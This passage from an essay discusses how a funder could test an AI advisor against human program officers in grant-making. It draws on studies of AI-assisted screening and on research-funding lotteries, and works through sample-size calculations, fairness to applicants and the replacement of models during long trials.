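Experts deferred to the AI about as much as the students did, with no significant difference overall in the published analysis. Wagh and Hanna, however, write in *The Future of Grant-Making*, MIT Solve's own account, that seasoned reviewers used the AI more selectively. They also say that it did not speed up individual reviews much, so this trial gives little support to the hope of equal quality at lower cost.

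Deference is useful if the advice is good, and the versions of the study differ slightly on whether it was. All three measure quality by the opinions of outside experts. In the first version, screeners who saw only verdicts chose better applications than either of the other groups. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than the unaided one. The latest revision, described in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), again finds an improvement only from verdicts without reasons. In all three, reasons made people comply more without making their choices better than verdicts alone did. The later versions also report that reasons led screeners to reject more applications that deserved to go forward, with some evidence that unconventional applications were affected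 most.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) recommends withholding the AI's reasons during screening. That might be sensible for a two-minute screening. But a program officer with three weeks could check the reasons, and a funder that hides them may not find out that the AI misread the budget.

The experiment is good evidence about how advice affects hurried people. It is weaker evidence about which applications deserve money, because it used only 48 applications, however many screeners took part, and relied on experts' opinions rather than results. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026. More capable models may give better advice, but they may also write more persuasive reasons when they are wrong.

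### Separate budgets

A funder that gives the AI and the officers separate budgets learns how the AI's picks turn out, including those the officers would have refused. If both choose from the same pool of projects, the funder pays once for the projects they agree on and funds each side's remaining picks.

The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has run a trial like this without AI. It compared its usual expert panel with distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. Both methods assessed the same applications, and the foundation set aside money for each method's choices. According to the foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)*, eight of the ten applications that the applicants recommended also reached the panel's final stage.

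The trial also shows why it matters whose time is counted. The average time one person spent reviewing fell by about 60%, but the total time spent reviewing each application at least tripled because many more people took part. A funder that counted only its panel's hours would conclude that it had saved a lot of time. AI can similarly shift work to applicants, for example by sending them long lists of questions that take days to answer.

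A trial with separate budgets can also test work done before anyone applies, such as an officer approaching a researcher who had no plans to apply, or an AI searching for neglected problems.

A separate budget doesn't provide an unfunded comparison group. If the AI's picks do better, that may be because it chose strong teams that would have found money elsewhere.

### A lottery among contested applications

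Several research funders already choose some grants by lot. In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals, sometimes fund the best ones directly, and draw lots among the rest. RoRI's *The experimental research funder's handbook* has case studies of four such funders, in Germany, Switzerland, Austria and New Zealand.

New Zealand's health research council began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants in 2013, so the losers form a fair comparison group, which few studies of research grants have. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 winners and losers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and earned 6% more citations. The result for papers is consistent with anything from a third fewer to 39% more, so the study doesn't show whether the grants raised output.

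The Volkswagen Foundation tested its jury against a lottery in its "Experiment!" programme, which funded 183 bold research ideas from more than 5,000 applications between 2013 and about 2020. In later rounds, the foundation funded some proposals chosen by the jury and others drawn by lot. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that the two groups had very similar publications, patents and later careers. Even if all 183 grants had been included and split evenly between the groups, the comparison would probably have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. So the jury may have had some skill at choosing among good proposals, but probably not a lot.

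To compare an AI with officers, a funder would draw lots only where they disagree:

1. Both advisors assess the same applications and seal their choices, along with forecasts of what each grant will achieve.
2. The funder pays for the applications that both chose and rejects those that neither chose.
3. It draws lots among the AI's contested picks, and separately among the officers', and funds half of each.
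4. Someone who doesn't know which advisor chose a project follows up all the contested applicants, funded or not, in the same way.

Suppose 45% of the AI's contested picks succeed with a grant and 35% succeed without one, compared with 30% and 5% for the officers' picks. The AI's picks succeed more often, but its grants raise the chance of success by only 10 percentage points, while the officers' grants raise it by 25. If the advisors had separate budgets, the funder would see only the 45% and 30% success rates and might choose the wrong advisor.

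### How many grants a trial needs

Suppose each advisor picks 20 of 200 applications, and they share 14. Only the other six on each side can show which advisor is better. Suppose that, in truth, 45% of the AI's contested picks would succeed and 30% of the officers'. The number of grants needed on each side is roughly:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.45 \times 0.55 + 0.30 \times 0.70)}{(0.45 - 0.30)^2} \approx 160$$

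The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The products in the second bracket measure how much luck affects each success rate. With six contested grants per side in each round, reaching 160 per side takes 27 rounds. At one round a year, a trial that began now would make its last grants in the 2050s.

That assumes the funder pays for every contested pick, which means 26 grants a round instead of 20. If it keeps to 20 and chooses among the contested picks by lot, it funds only three from each side.

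| What the funder does | Grants per round | Contested picks needed on each side | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds all contested picks and compares success rates | 26 | 160 funded | 27 |
| Funds half by lot and compares success rates | 20 | 160 funded | 53 |
| Funds half by lot and compares what the grants added | 20 | 255 funded, 255 unfunded | 85 |

The last row uses the success rates from the lottery example, where the two advisors' gains also differ by 15 points. Each gain is the difference between two uncertain rates, so the comparison needs more cases. A lottery lets us answer a better question, but it takes about three times as many rounds. Halving the gap between the advisors would roughly quadruple all these numbers.

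Proving that an AI is nearly as good as human program officers is harder than detecting a large difference between them. For example, the funder that could accept a 4% loss of value in return for cheaper assessment makes 20 grants per round. If 40% of them normally succeed, a 4% loss is about a third of one success per round. All of that loss would fall on the six contested grants, lowering their success rate by about five percentage points. Ruling out a loss of that size, by the same statistical standards, takes more than 1,300 funded grants on each side, or about 220 rounds.

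Stafford and colleagues reached a similar view by working through a trial of lotteries against ordinary panels at a British health research funder. The trial would need 132 funded grants in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in benefit to patients. At a 20% success rate, that means 1,320 applications. A funder that could enter 180 a year would need 7.3 years just to make the awards, and the final results would arrive in about year 17. The trial might cost only £1 million, because the funder would have given out the grant money anyway.

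Funders could save time by pooling their rounds. Ten funders that each held two such rounds a year would complete 27 rounds in under 18 months, and 85 in a little over four years. They would still have to wait for the grants' results, unless they settled for an early measure. Pooling also makes the findings more general, since Stafford and colleagues warn that findings from one funder may not apply to another with different applicants.

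To combine their results, funders would have to agree on what counts as success and run the AI in the same way. They should also compare the advisors within each funder first, so that a funder with easy projects doesn't distort the total. Even then, an AI that is better than program officers at choosing clinics but worse at choosing physics experiments could look about equal to them overall, and each funder might have too few grants to show the difference.

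### When a few grants produce most of the value

These figures weight every success equally. De Freitas and colleagues note that in the search for new ideas, one exceptional idea is worth more than dozens of average ones. Research funders and many philanthropists would say the same of their grants.

Suppose an ordinary success is worth 1 unit and a great one is worth 100. The AI's contested picks succeed 45% of the time, but none is great, so they average 0.45 units each. The officers' picks succeed 30% of the time, and 2% of all their picks are great, so they average about 2.3 units, five times as much. A trial that compared success rates would have an 80% chance of favouring the AI, and enlarging it would make the funder more confident in the wrong answer.

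Measuring average value doesn't solve the problem by itself. On average, 160 grants chosen by the officers would produce about three great successes, but any number from one to six would be unsurprising, so their measured average could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 4 units. One lucky great success would more than double the AI's average, from 0.45 to about 1.1. The decision to replace a department could then depend on one or two projects, and on whether a reviewer classed them as great.

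A trial that counts only great successes needs about 1,140 grants on each side, or 190 of the rounds described above, to distinguish an advisor that finds them 4% of the time from one that finds them 2% of the time. For this reason, Stafford and colleagues class exceptional scientific advances among the hardest outcomes to test.

Funders could instead work backwards from the great successes. If many funders kept both advisors' sealed rankings of every application, they could wait for 20 great successes and check which advisor had ranked each one higher. If one advisor had ranked 15 of the 20 higher, the difference would probably not be luck. But if only 2% of grants become great successes, it would take 1,000 grants to produce 20. The comparison is also fair only where a lottery decided who got the money, because officers who chose the grants will have ranked nearly all of them highly.

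### Fairness to applicants

In each round of the example, the contested lottery leaves three applicants whom the officers would have funded without grants, and funds three whom the officers would have refused. An applicant might reasonably object to losing a grant for the sake of an experiment.

The most direct reply is to spend extra money and fund both advisors' choices. RoRI's *Volkswagen Foundation introduces experimental Distributed Peer Review* explains that the foundation paid for both methods' choices so that no applicant or discipline would be at a disadvantage. A funder that can't afford this can truthfully say that it doesn't know which advisor is right about the contested applications. Every application in the draw has the support of at least one advisor.

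Applicants seem to accept lotteries better than funders fear. The Volkswagen Foundation received no complaints about its lottery. The British Academy has drawn lots for small grants in the humanities and social sciences since 2022, and its chief executive spoke of greater acceptance among rejected applicants, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). But reviewers had judged every entry in those lotteries good enough to fund. Applicants may be less willing to accept losing to a project that only the AI advisor recommended.

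The funder should describe the trial in its call for proposals and then follow that description, which CRANE failed to do. It should also let officers remove applications for legal or safety reasons before the draw, and record each removal, because the trial no longer tests the AI if officers remove half of its picks.

A lottery can also change who applies. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, so most of the change came from who applied. If an AI trial attracts different applicants, its results may apply less well to the applicants the funder would get in an ordinary year.

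### Officers who behave differently

Officers who know they are competing with an AI may work harder than usual, or avoid risky recommendations that could embarrass them. If they see its advice, they may gradually stop checking it. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how this problem could get worse as AI improves, because it is harder and more expensive to motivate people to watch for failures that are rare and unpredictable.

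Some of this change should count as part of the result, because a funder that adopts AI will have officers who are used to it. A trial that ends while officers are still curious and careful will overestimate how much they check the AI's advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design trials in which people see an algorithm's advice repeatedly. A simple precaution is to run the trial for several rounds and report the last ones separately.

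An officer who sees AI advice on half of the applications may learn to look for the same things in the other half, which would make the advice seem less useful than it is. Assigning whole teams to work with or without AI avoids this, but leaves the funder with a handful of teams to compare instead of hundreds of applications.

Officers can also write down their own recommendation before they see the AI's, as several of MIT Solve's screeners suggested in interviews. The funder can then compare the officer's unaided choice with the final one for every application and see when the AI changed the officer's mind. This takes longer, and committing to an opinion first may make officers less willing to change it, so it tests a slightly different way of using AI from showing officers the advice at the start.

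### A model retired before the results arrive

If the awards take seven years and the results another ten, it may be worth starting a trial of a fixed procedure whose model can be replaced, but hardly worth starting a trial of a single model. The funder decides the rest of the procedure in advance, including how the model's answers are turned into a ranking. It also sets a written schedule for replacing the model, for example once a year, and makes each replacement only if the new model passes the same altered-application tests as the old one. At each change, both models assess the same round of applications so the funder can see how many recommendations differ.

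The result will be an average across all the models used. If later models are much better, the average will understate how good the current one is. If the newest model has a serious new fault, the average may not show it. The funder can check whether the AI's results improve from one model to the next, but each model will have made only a few contested picks.

Wider lotteries would produce evidence that stays useful for longer. When a funder draws lots among all its fundable applications, as the British Academy does, the winners are a random sample of those applications. Their results can test any advisor's ranking, including that of a model built after the draw, provided the model hasn't learned how the projects turned out. In the Academy's latest reported round, about 60% of the more than 1,100 applications passed its quality threshold, so some 660 projects entered a single draw. The Academy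 extended its lottery to 2028 partly because three years were too short to see what grants lasting up to two years had achieved.
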